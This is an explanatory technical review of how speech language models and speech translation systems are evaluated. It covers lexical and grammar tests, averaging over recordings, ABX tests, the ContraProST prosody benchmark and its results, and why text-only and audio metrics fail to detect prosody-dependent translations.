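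Testers can also choose to leave out part of a model's probability. GSLM2 has one set of prediction heads for each stream and another head that generates speech. Higuchi and colleagues scored with the stream heads and counted only the moments when a unit changes, so the length of a vowel hardly matters. A version with 300 million parameters scored 76.3% on sWUGGY and 67.2% on sBLIMP this way, compared with 66.7% and 56.3% using the generating head, which also predicts how long each unit lasts. The higher scores are better evidence of what the network has learned about language, but the model generates speech with the head that scored lower.

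Commercial speech models usually return no probabilities for recordings, so Higuchi and colleagues prompted them to choose between the two recordings in each pair, presented in both orders. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 83.5% on sWUGGY and 91.0% on sBLIMP, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 86.2% and 88.1%. These models have learned from large amounts of text, so they could be choosing by what they know about written English. Gemma 4 12B scored 43.8% on sWUGGY, below chance, but unusable answers counted as wrong, so some of its errors may have been answers in the wrong format rather than wrong choices.

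### One word, countless recordings

Hopton and colleagues (October 2026) object that sWUGGY and sBLIMP may not measure what their names suggest, even when a model supplies every probability. No two recordings of a word are the same, because speakers, microphones, rooms and moods differ. A speech language model gives each recording its own probability, and the probability of the word is the sum over all of them:

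P(words) = Σ P(recording), over every possible recording of the words

A test pair contains only one recording of each member. Its log-probability has two parts:

log P(recording) = log P(words) + log P(recording | words)

The test is supposed to compare how probable the words are, but the outcome can depend on how typical each recording is among all the ways of saying the same words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "brick" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "blick" 1 in 10,000. The recording of "brick" has an unusual intonation and accounts for a millionth of the word's probability, while the recording of "blick" is ordinary and accounts for a ten-thousandth. The recording of "brick" then has a probability of 1 in a billion, and the recording of "blick" 1 in 100 million. The model fails the pair, although it gives the word "brick" ten times the probability of "blick".

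The objection does not apply to SALMon's consistency tasks. Both recordings in a pair contain the same words, so the part of the score that depends on the words cancels, leaving the part the test is meant to compare.

### Averaging over synthetic recordings

Nobody can list every recording of a sentence, so Hopton and colleagues estimate the sum by importance sampling. They have a speech synthesiser with many voices read the sentence 500 times and weight each result:

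P(words) ≈ (1/N) × Σ 1[ recording n contains the words ] × p(recording n) / q(recording n)

Here p is the probability under the speech language model and q is the probability under the synthesiser. The bracket is 1 if a speech recognition program transcribes the intended words and 0 otherwise, which excludes the synthesiser's mistakes.

Dividing by q corrects for recordings that the synthesiser produces too often or too rarely. Suppose a word had only two possible recordings, a clear one with p = 0.001 and a mumbled one with p = 0.003, for a true total of 0.004. If the synthesiser produces the clear one 90% of the time (q = 0.9), the expected average of p is only 0.0012. The expected average of p / q is 0.9 × (0.001 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.003 / 0.1) = 0.004. To get the probability of a single word in its context, Hopton and colleagues divide the estimate for the sentence up to and including that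 word by the estimate for the part of the sentence before it.

Hopton and colleagues tested the method on data from an earlier experiment with human listeners. Pupils widen when listening takes effort, and one theory holds that less probable words take more effort. In the experiment, 21 people with normal hearing listened to 162 sentences, some with a predictable ending ("The doctor prescribes the drug") and some without ("Bill might discuss the foam"). The researchers used the surprisal of each word, its negative log-probability, to predict pupil size about a second later. In all four speech language models they tested, surprisal averaged over many recordings predicted pupil size better than surprisal from the single recording the listeners heard.

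But the effect was small. For GSLM, the averaged surprisal raised the log-likelihood of new pupil measurements by 0.0041 over a baseline that included only the listener and the sentence, while surprisal from the single recording lowered it by 0.0004. When the baseline also included the time elapsed in the sentence, neither kind of surprisal improved the predictions significantly, and neither did surprisal computed by GPT-2 from the transcripts. The experiment modestly supports the idea that listeners respond to words more than to particular recordings. Hopton and colleagues did not rescore sWUGGY or sBLIMP, so the experiment does not show how many pairs in either test would change their result.

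Rescoring them would be difficult. Even on ordinary English sentences, the method gave no estimate for 18% to 34% of the words, depending on the model. The speech recognition check is a particular problem for foils, because Higuchi and colleagues found that Whisper tends to replace invented words with real ones and to alter faulty verb endings. If the check rejected correct recordings of "blick" or "dogs eats meat" for this reason, the foils would get too little probability, and models would pass too easily.

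### Partial safeguards

Test builders can limit the influence of a particular recording in simpler ways. For their French and German versions of sBLIMP, Higuchi and colleagues synthesised every pair in six voices and averaged the accuracy across them. Using the same voice for both sentences in a pair removes much of the difference between speakers, and averaging prevents any single voice from determining the score.

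Averaging accuracy across voices is still different from adding up probabilities. If the foil is slightly more probable in five voices and the correct sentence is much more probable in the sixth, the pair scores one out of six, even though the correct sentence may have the higher total probability. Using several voices also cannot remove a fault that they share. For example, a synthesiser that spelled out "WHO" in every voice would reveal the foil in all six.

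Some written contrasts also disappear in speech. The French verb forms *aurais* and *aurait* sound the same, so a recording cannot show which one is right. Higuchi and colleagues had a language model remove such pairs, and native speakers checked a sample of 50 in each language.

### Comparing representations with ABX

An encoder that turns speech into vectors may have no probabilities to compare. Researchers then use an ABX test with three recordings. A and B belong to different categories, and X belongs to the same category as one of them. The encoder passes if X's vectors are closer to those of the recording in its category. Chance is again 50%.

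Higuchi and colleagues used ABX to test whether GSLM2's encoder separates short sequences of three speech sounds. Because people speak at different speeds, a program aligns the recordings in time before comparing their vectors. The encoder was wrong in 2.54% of cases when all three recordings came from one speaker. The error rate was 3.13% when X came from a different speaker, a condition that directly tests whether differences between voices hide differences between sounds.

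Prosodic ABX tests from 2026 apply the same comparison to prosody (stress, pauses, intonation and tone of voice). An encoder passes if its vectors group recordings by how somebody said the words. As with the probes for grammar, a pass doesn't show whether a model built on the vectors would use the difference.

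## Tone of voice in speech translation

"These are German teachers" has two German translations. If the speaker stresses "German", the teachers teach the language, and the translation is *Dies sind Deutschlehrer*. If the speaker stresses "teachers", they come from Germany, and it is *Dies sind deutsche Lehrer*. Because the English words are the same, only a system that uses the stress can get both right. An ABX test shows whether an encoder's vectors separate two ways of saying something, while a translation shows whether the difference affects the system's output.

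A cascaded speech translation system transcribes the speech, losing most of the prosody, and then translates the transcript. An end-to-end system translates directly from the audio, so it could use the stress. Ordinary test sets contain few sentences where this matters. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 systems on 16 test sets, using quality estimation for its main scores. Cascades were the most reliable overall, although some language models with speech input matched them. That ranking doesn't show whether any system responds to tone of voice.

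### Korean question words

*Prosody in Cascade and Direct Speech-to-Text Translation* (Zhou, Lam and colleagues, 2024) tests whether speech translation systems use tone of voice, using Korean sentences in which the word for "who" can also mean "somebody". Depending on the pitch at the end, *nuga gaiphessdaeyo* means "I heard somebody is joining in", "Has somebody joined in?" or "Who joined in?" The test set has 3,552 recordings by two native speakers. For each recording, a system passes only if it scores the correct translation above the translations of all the other readings of the same words.

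The researchers compared Whisper translating directly from the audio with a cascade of Whisper and a text translation model. In 1,950 recordings, a question mark in the transcript would not show which meaning was intended, such as "Who joined in?" or "Has somebody joined in?" On these, the medium-sized Whisper scored 48.9% and the cascade 39.2%. Always choosing the "who" type of question when it was available, and guessing otherwise, would have scored 42.8%. The direct system therefore used some of the prosody, but beat this rule by only six points.

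On the other 1,602 recordings, a question mark is enough to identify the right reading. The text model scored 40.8% from perfect transcripts with question marks, and Whisper scored 33.6% from the audio. Neither beat random guessing (41.3%), because all the systems favoured "who" questions. Zhou and colleagues also note that their translations differ in much more than the tested contrast, which may have affected the scores.

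### How ContraProST makes an item

*Speech Is More than Words* (Tsiamas, Sperber and colleagues, 2024) introduced ContraProST, which covers five kinds of prosody in translation from English into German, Spanish and Japanese. The table gives one example of each kind from the paper.

| Kind of prosody | Sentence | Two ways of saying it | Items for German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence stress | These are German teachers. | Stress on "German" or on "teachers" | 277 |
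| Pauses | John laughed at the party. | Pause after "laughed" (he was there) or after "at" (he mocked it) | 276 |
| Intonation | You can solve this problem | Falling (a statement) or rising (a question) | 173 |
| Emotion | The surgery went as expected. | Happy (it succeeded) or sad (it did not) | 373 |
| Politeness | Can you move your car? | A polite request or a rude demand | 212 |

Programs did nearly all the work. GPT-4 wrote the sentences from a description of one kind of prosody and a few examples by the researchers, including "They are German teachers". It also marked two ways of saying each sentence and explained what each meant. In the teachers example, one version has "German" in capitals between asterisks, and the other marks "teachers" the same way. This step produced 5,605 usable sentences.

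A speech synthesiser from OpenAI then read both versions of each sentence in six voices, about 66,000 recordings in all. The capitals and asterisks made it stress the marked word, though not reliably. Whisper transcribed the recordings, and the researchers discarded any in which a word came out wrong. To check the stress, a program measured each word's loudness, pitch and duration and combined them:

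stress(word) = 0.5 × loudness + 0.3 × pitch + 0.2 × duration

It then rated the recording by how far the intended word stood out:

rating = 2 × stress(intended word) − stress(word stressed in the other version) − average stress of all words but the intended one

Suppose the stress values are 0.2 for "These", 0.2 for "are", 0.9 for "German" and 0.5 for "teachers". If "German" is the intended word, the rating is 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0. If "teachers" is the intended word, the same recording gets 1.0 − 0.9 − 0.43 = −0.33. The researchers kept the highest-rated voice for each version and dropped the sentence if its rating was below a threshold.

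For emotions, a classifier estimated how likely the recording was to express the intended emotion rather than the other one in the pair. No classifier was available for politeness, so the researchers reused the emotion classifier, with weights that GPT-4 suggested. About half of all sentences (2,763) passed the checks, including 185 of the 199 that contrasted a neutral with an angry voice but only one of the 200 meant to sound happy in one version and sad in the other.

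GPT-4 also wrote three translations, one for the plain sentence and one for each of the two ways of saying it. It then chose the best of the three for each spoken version separately. If it chose the same translation for both, the researchers removed the item as useless.

They also removed items in which the translation of either version was much longer or shorter than the plain one, keeping only those with a word-count ratio between 0.75 and 1.25. Taken literally, this rule would reject the teachers example. *Dies sind Deutschlehrer* has three words and *Dies sind deutsche Lehrer* has four, so the ratio is either 1.33 or exactly 0.75, neither of which lies between the limits. The German set includes 42 of the 147 sentences with this kind of adjective and good recordings. The finished sets have 1,311 items for German, 1,294 for Spanish and 1,386 for Japanese.

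### The global and directional conditions

Every item is a two-by-two item with two recordings, x₁ and x₂, and two translations, y₁ and y₂. In the example, x₁ has the stress on "German" and y₁ is *Dies sind Deutschlehrer*. Let f(y | x) be a score for how well translation y goes with recording x. A system meets the global condition if it scores the right translation higher for both recordings:

f(y₁ | x₁) > f(y₂ | x₁) and f(y₂ | x₂) > f(y₁ | x₂)

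The directional condition requires only that the two differences add up to more than zero, the same sum that removes fixed preferences in the image tests:

f(y₁ | x₁) − f(y₂ | x₁) + f(y₂ | x₂) − f(y₁ | x₂) > 0

The invented scores below meet the directional condition but not the global one.

| | *Deutschlehrer* | *deutsche Lehrer* |
|---|---|---|
| Stress on "German" | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Stress on "teachers" | 0.8 | 1.4 |

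This system scores *deutsche Lehrer* higher than *Deutschlehrer* for both recordings, so it fails the global condition. But the stress on "German" raises the score of *Deutschlehrer* by 0.1 and lowers that of *deutsche Lehrer* by 0.1. The directional sum is 0.9 − 1.3 + 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the stress moved the scores in the right direction.

A system that ignores the audio cannot meet either condition, because both rows of its table are identical. To pass globally, it would have to score *Deutschlehrer* both above and below *deutsche Lehrer*, and its directional sum is zero. A system that guesses at random would meet the directional condition half the time and the global one a quarter of the time. As in the image tests, a global score below chance usually means that a system favours one translation regardless of the recording.

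### Two scores for the same conditions

The first score is a normalised likelihood, the probability of the translation given the recording divided by its probability given an empty recording:

f(y | x) = P(y | x) / P(y | empty recording)

Tsiamas and colleagues also divide both probabilities by the translation's length, but the length cancels out. The score is the gain from the recording, expressed as a ratio instead of a difference between logarithms, so the directional condition adds up ratios of very different sizes. If the ratios for *deutsche Lehrer* are around 1,000 and those for *Deutschlehrer* around 10, the sum depends almost entirely on the first translation.

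For a cascade, the researchers averaged the translation's probability over the five most likely transcripts, weighting each transcript by its probability. Stress can affect this score if it changes the transcripts' words, punctuation or weights.

The likelihood does not measure what a system would write itself, so the second score rates the system's own translations. The system translates both recordings, and xCOMET, a version of COMET, rates each result against both reference translations. If the system writes *Dies sind Deutschlehrer* when it should, the rating against y₁ is higher than the rating against y₂. xCOMET receives no audio, but that doesn't matter here because the recording has already determined which reference is right. The metric only has to measure which of the two German references the output resembles more.

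### Results from 2024

Tsiamas and colleagues tested 31 systems, 10 of them end-to-end and 21 cascades. The table gives the results for five, averaged over the three languages. The last column shows each system's xCOMET score for general translation quality.

| System | Directional, likelihood | Global, likelihood | Directional, quality | Global, quality | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T v2, end-to-end | 61.8% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 13.1% | 0.975 |
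| SALMONN 13B, end-to-end | 61.5% | 7.2% | 42.9% | 14.8% | 0.933 |
| SeamlessM4T v2, as a cascade | 60.3% | 11.2% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 0.979 |
| Whisper and NLLB, cascade | 61.2% | 4.5% | 23.3% | 5.2% | 0.980 |
| HuBERT and NLLB, cascade | 40.5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 2.5% | 0.956 |

Most systems scored close to 60% on directional likelihood, slightly better than guessing, and around 10% or lower on global quality. Whisper with NLLB had the highest xCOMET score of the five systems but scored only 5.2% on global quality, about a third as much as SALMONN, which had the lowest xCOMET score. A developer choosing by xCOMET would have picked a system that barely responds to prosody.

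SeamlessM4T offers the fairest comparison because it can run both end-to-end and as a cascade. The same network scored 13.1% on global quality end-to-end and 8.9% as a cascade. Across all 31 systems, this score ranged from 7.6% to 14.8% for end-to-end systems and 1.3% to 8.9% for cascades. A regression that grouped related systems confirmed the end-to-end advantage in German and Spanish. In Japanese, the lead over cascades with punctuated transcripts narrowly missed statistical significance. Larger systems did not score significantly higher.

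The quality scores need a different baseline from the likelihood scores. If a system writes the same translation for both recordings, its directional sum is zero and it fails. If it writes two different translations for reasons unrelated to prosody, it still passes about half the time. The HuBERT cascade's 19.0% on directional quality shows how much such passes can add, because its transcripts have no punctuation and prosody can hardly reach its translation model. Misheard words may account for much of that score. SeamlessM4T scored 38.5%, about twice as high.

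Intonation was the only kind of prosody that the systems handled consistently. Even cascades could handle it, because a transcript can end in a question mark. The choice of recordings may have helped the cascades, since the researchers used the probability Whisper gave to a question mark to check whether a recording sounded like a question, and so kept recordings that Whisper punctuates correctly. Sentence stress, as in the teachers example, was the hardest kind.

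The cascade with SeamlessM4T also beat the one with Whisper. Tsiamas and colleagues suspect that SeamlessM4T more often replaces spoken words with synonyms that fit the tone. They note that it gets 11% of words wrong, compared with 4% for Whisper. This is weak support, since misrecognizing more words would also produce more differences between the two transcripts.

### Training systems to use prosody

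Results have improved somewhat since then. *PLaST* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added a second encoder, trained to recognise emotion in speech, to a translation system. The translation model can use this encoder's output alongside the representation of the words. Average directional likelihood rose from 60.0% for the system they built on to 65.0%, and global likelihood rose from 9.9% to 14.1%. In a separate experiment with Spanish, removing the second encoder lowered the likelihood score from 62.9% to 54.3%, but lowered BLEU on ordinary Spanish-English recordings only from 41.80 to 41.38.

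A speech language model can also transcribe the speech first, then translate with access to both the recording and the transcript. In *Listening or Reading?*, Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) found that such a model relied almost entirely on the transcript. They estimated that the speech contributed about 2% of the information the model used to translate. On ContraProST, its global quality averaged 16.6% in German and Spanish, compared with 15.3% when the same model translated from the transcript alone.

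They then replaced part of the transcript with unrelated words in a quarter of the training examples, so that the model had to use the recording to translate correctly. The speech's contribution rose to about 5% and global quality to 17.7%. Without the recording, the retrained model scored 15.4%, so the audio added 2.2 points instead of 1.3.

These scores are not comparable with those from 2024. xCOMET often gave both references the same score, and Romero-Díaz and colleagues gave such ties half credit instead of counting them as failures, so a system that ignores the audio can score above zero. Their text generation is also partly random, which means the same transcript can lead to different translations. The version without the recording is therefore the right baseline for each model.

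### Why COMETKiwi scores exactly 50%

Developers of speech translation systems also need a metric that can identify the correct translation. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, used ContraProST as a challenge set for metrics. A metric receives a recording or its transcript, rates a pair of translations, and passes if it rates the correct one higher.

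COMETKiwi scored 50.0% in German, in Spanish and in Japanese. This isn't the result of guessing, which would usually miss 50% by a point or so. COMETKiwi reads the transcript, and the transcript is the same for both recordings:

| Stressed word | Transcript | Correct translation | COMETKiwi's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | These are German teachers. | *Deutschlehrer* | *deutsche Lehrer* | Wrong |
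| teachers | These are German teachers. | *deutsche Lehrer* | *deutsche Lehrer* | Right |

If it scored *Deutschlehrer* higher, it would get the first row right and the second wrong. Either way it gets one of the two right, so it must score 50% unless it rates the two translations equally. The same holds for any metric that reads only this transcript, however well it judges translations in general. Likewise, text-based scores cannot show whether a translation conveys the emotion in the emotional recordings from the comparison by Papi and colleagues.

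### Metrics that receive the audio

Züfle and colleagues expected metrics that process speech to do better. They tested two existing ones, BLASER and SpeechQE, and trained a new family, SpeechCOMET, which works like COMET except that a speech encoder supplies the vector for the source. The training data were 33,721 human-rated translations and 229 hours of audio. They also had Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter language model that accepts audio, score each translation from 0 to 1.

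The table compares each metric's accuracy on ContraProST with its general agreement with human ratings, measured by Kendall's τ on translations of conference talks into German and Chinese.

| Metric | Input | Agreement with people | German | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | Transcript | 0.346 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| BLASER | Audio | 0.244 | 51.0% | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| SpeechQE | Audio | 0.298 | 26.1% | 20.0% | 38.2% |
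| SpeechCOMET with Whisper's encoder | Audio | 0.178 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, after further training | Audio | 0.401 | 21.1% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, after further training | Audio and transcript | 0.499 | 17.8% | 8.8% | 20.4% |

None of them reliably recognises the right translation. BLASER did significantly better than chance on one kind of prosody, intonation, scoring 56.0%. Telling Qwen2.5-Omni to pay attention to stress, pauses and tone did not help.

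The scores far below 50% come from ties. Qwen2.5-Omni often gives both translations the same number, and Züfle and colleagues count a tie as an error. If a share t of the pairs are ties and the metric is right on half of the others, its accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − t) / 2

Qwen2.5-Omni scored 14.0% in German when it received only the transcript. Its accuracy was exactly 50% when ties were excluded, so 72% of the pairs must have been ties. Ties also distort SpeechQE's scores. Its higher score in Japanese (38.2%) than in Spanish (20.0%) does not show that it performed better in Japanese, because fewer ties would produce the same rise. If ties had received half credit, every metric that cannot use prosody would have scored 50%.

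### Three explanations

Züfle and colleagues propose three reasons for the failure. The first is that some encoders lose information about the voice. The researchers trained small classifiers to recover the speaker's gender, intonation or emotion from each metric's representation of the recording. This worked for Whisper and Qwen2.5-Omni, but hardly at all for SpeechCOMET with SONAR, an encoder trained to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors. Two recordings of "These are German teachers" contain the same words, so this kind of training may remove the difference between them.

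The second reason is that metrics may score the translation without using the recording. The researchers replaced every source with one from another example and measured how much each metric's agreement with human ratings fell. It fell by 0.249 for COMETKiwi, but by 0.031 or less for the SpeechCOMET versions that take only audio, which is small enough to be due to chance. For another version, which takes both the recording and the transcript, swapping the recordings lowered agreement by 0.014, and swapping the transcripts lowered it by 0.172.

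This doesn't explain the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose agreement fell by 0.255 when it received the wrong recordings. The model uses the words in the recordings, and classifiers could recover the speaker's gender from its internal representations, but its ratings did not reflect gender or prosody. The third explanation is that metrics don't learn to use such information from their training data, because human raters seldom see translations whose quality depends on it. The researchers inferred this from the other results and did not test it by training a metric on data with many such translations.

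Audio-language models show a similar pattern outside translation. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) distinguishes models that fail to perceive prosody from those that misinterpret it and those that represent it internally but don't use it. Most tests grade only the final answer, which looks the same in all three cases.

### The speaker's gender

Züfle and colleagues also used MuST-SHE, a set of English talks with translations into Spanish, French and Italian. In these languages, the form of a word can depend on the speaker's gender. In an Italian translation of "I was curious about that", "curious" becomes *curiosa* if the speaker is a woman and *curioso* if the speaker is a man. Each pair contains both forms, and the speaker's gender determines which one is correct.

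Unlike ContraProST, MuST-SHE does not include each sentence in two voices, so a metric without audio can score above 50%. COMETKiwi, which uses no audio, scored 61.5% in Spanish, 60.6% in French and 55.2% in Italian, all significantly above chance, perhaps because some sentences hint at who is speaking. A score of 60% on MuST-SHE is therefore not evidence that a metric uses the voice. The best SpeechCOMET result was 58.0%, from a version that also uses the transcript.

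Translation systems do use the speaker's voice, at least in part. In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) deleted small parts of recordings to find which sounds determine a system's choice of gender. In translations into French, removing the 5% of the sound that mattered most switched over 70% of feminine forms to masculine, counting only cases where the system still produced one of the two words. Only about 30% of masculine forms ever switched to feminine. The researchers suggest that the system may default to the masculine unless the voice provides evidence for the feminine.

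Inferring a speaker's gender from their voice is contentious because pitch is an imperfect sign of gender. Conti and colleagues warn that transgender people and people with voice disorders could get worse translations. MuST-SHE has only two gender categories, so it also cannot reward neutral wording that avoids the choice.

### What ContraProST leaves open

All of ContraProST's recordings are synthetic. Tsiamas and colleagues name weak prosody in the recordings as the most important flaw in the data, ahead of faulty translations and meanings that are too similar. Systems may therefore fail some items in which a human listener might not hear the intended stress either. The researchers recommend having people check the items. Without a human score, it is hard to say how far the systems are from the best possible score. Synthetic voices also don't hesitate, mumble or talk over one another as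 people do, so a system that passes could still fail with natural speech.

Another difficulty is that the prompt encouraged GPT-4 to make the two translations differ, although a change in tone does not always call for different words. For an angry "This will only take a minute", GPT-4 added *also machen Sie keinen Aufstand* ("so don't make a fuss"), which the speaker never said. The length rule removed that item, but less obvious additions may remain, and a system that translated both recordings with the same neutral sentence would fail even if a human translator would have done the same. This matters most for emotion and politeness. The teachers sentence is less affected, because its two German translations describe different people and neither can be right for both recordings.

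ContraProST also cannot show how often prosody matters in real conversations. Its sentences are ambiguous by design, and Züfle and colleagues think such cases may make up only a small fraction of all translations. The surrounding conversation would often settle the meaning. If somebody has just asked who teaches French at the school, "These are German teachers" is clear without the stress. Tsiamas and colleagues leave open how much of the problem a system could solve by using context.
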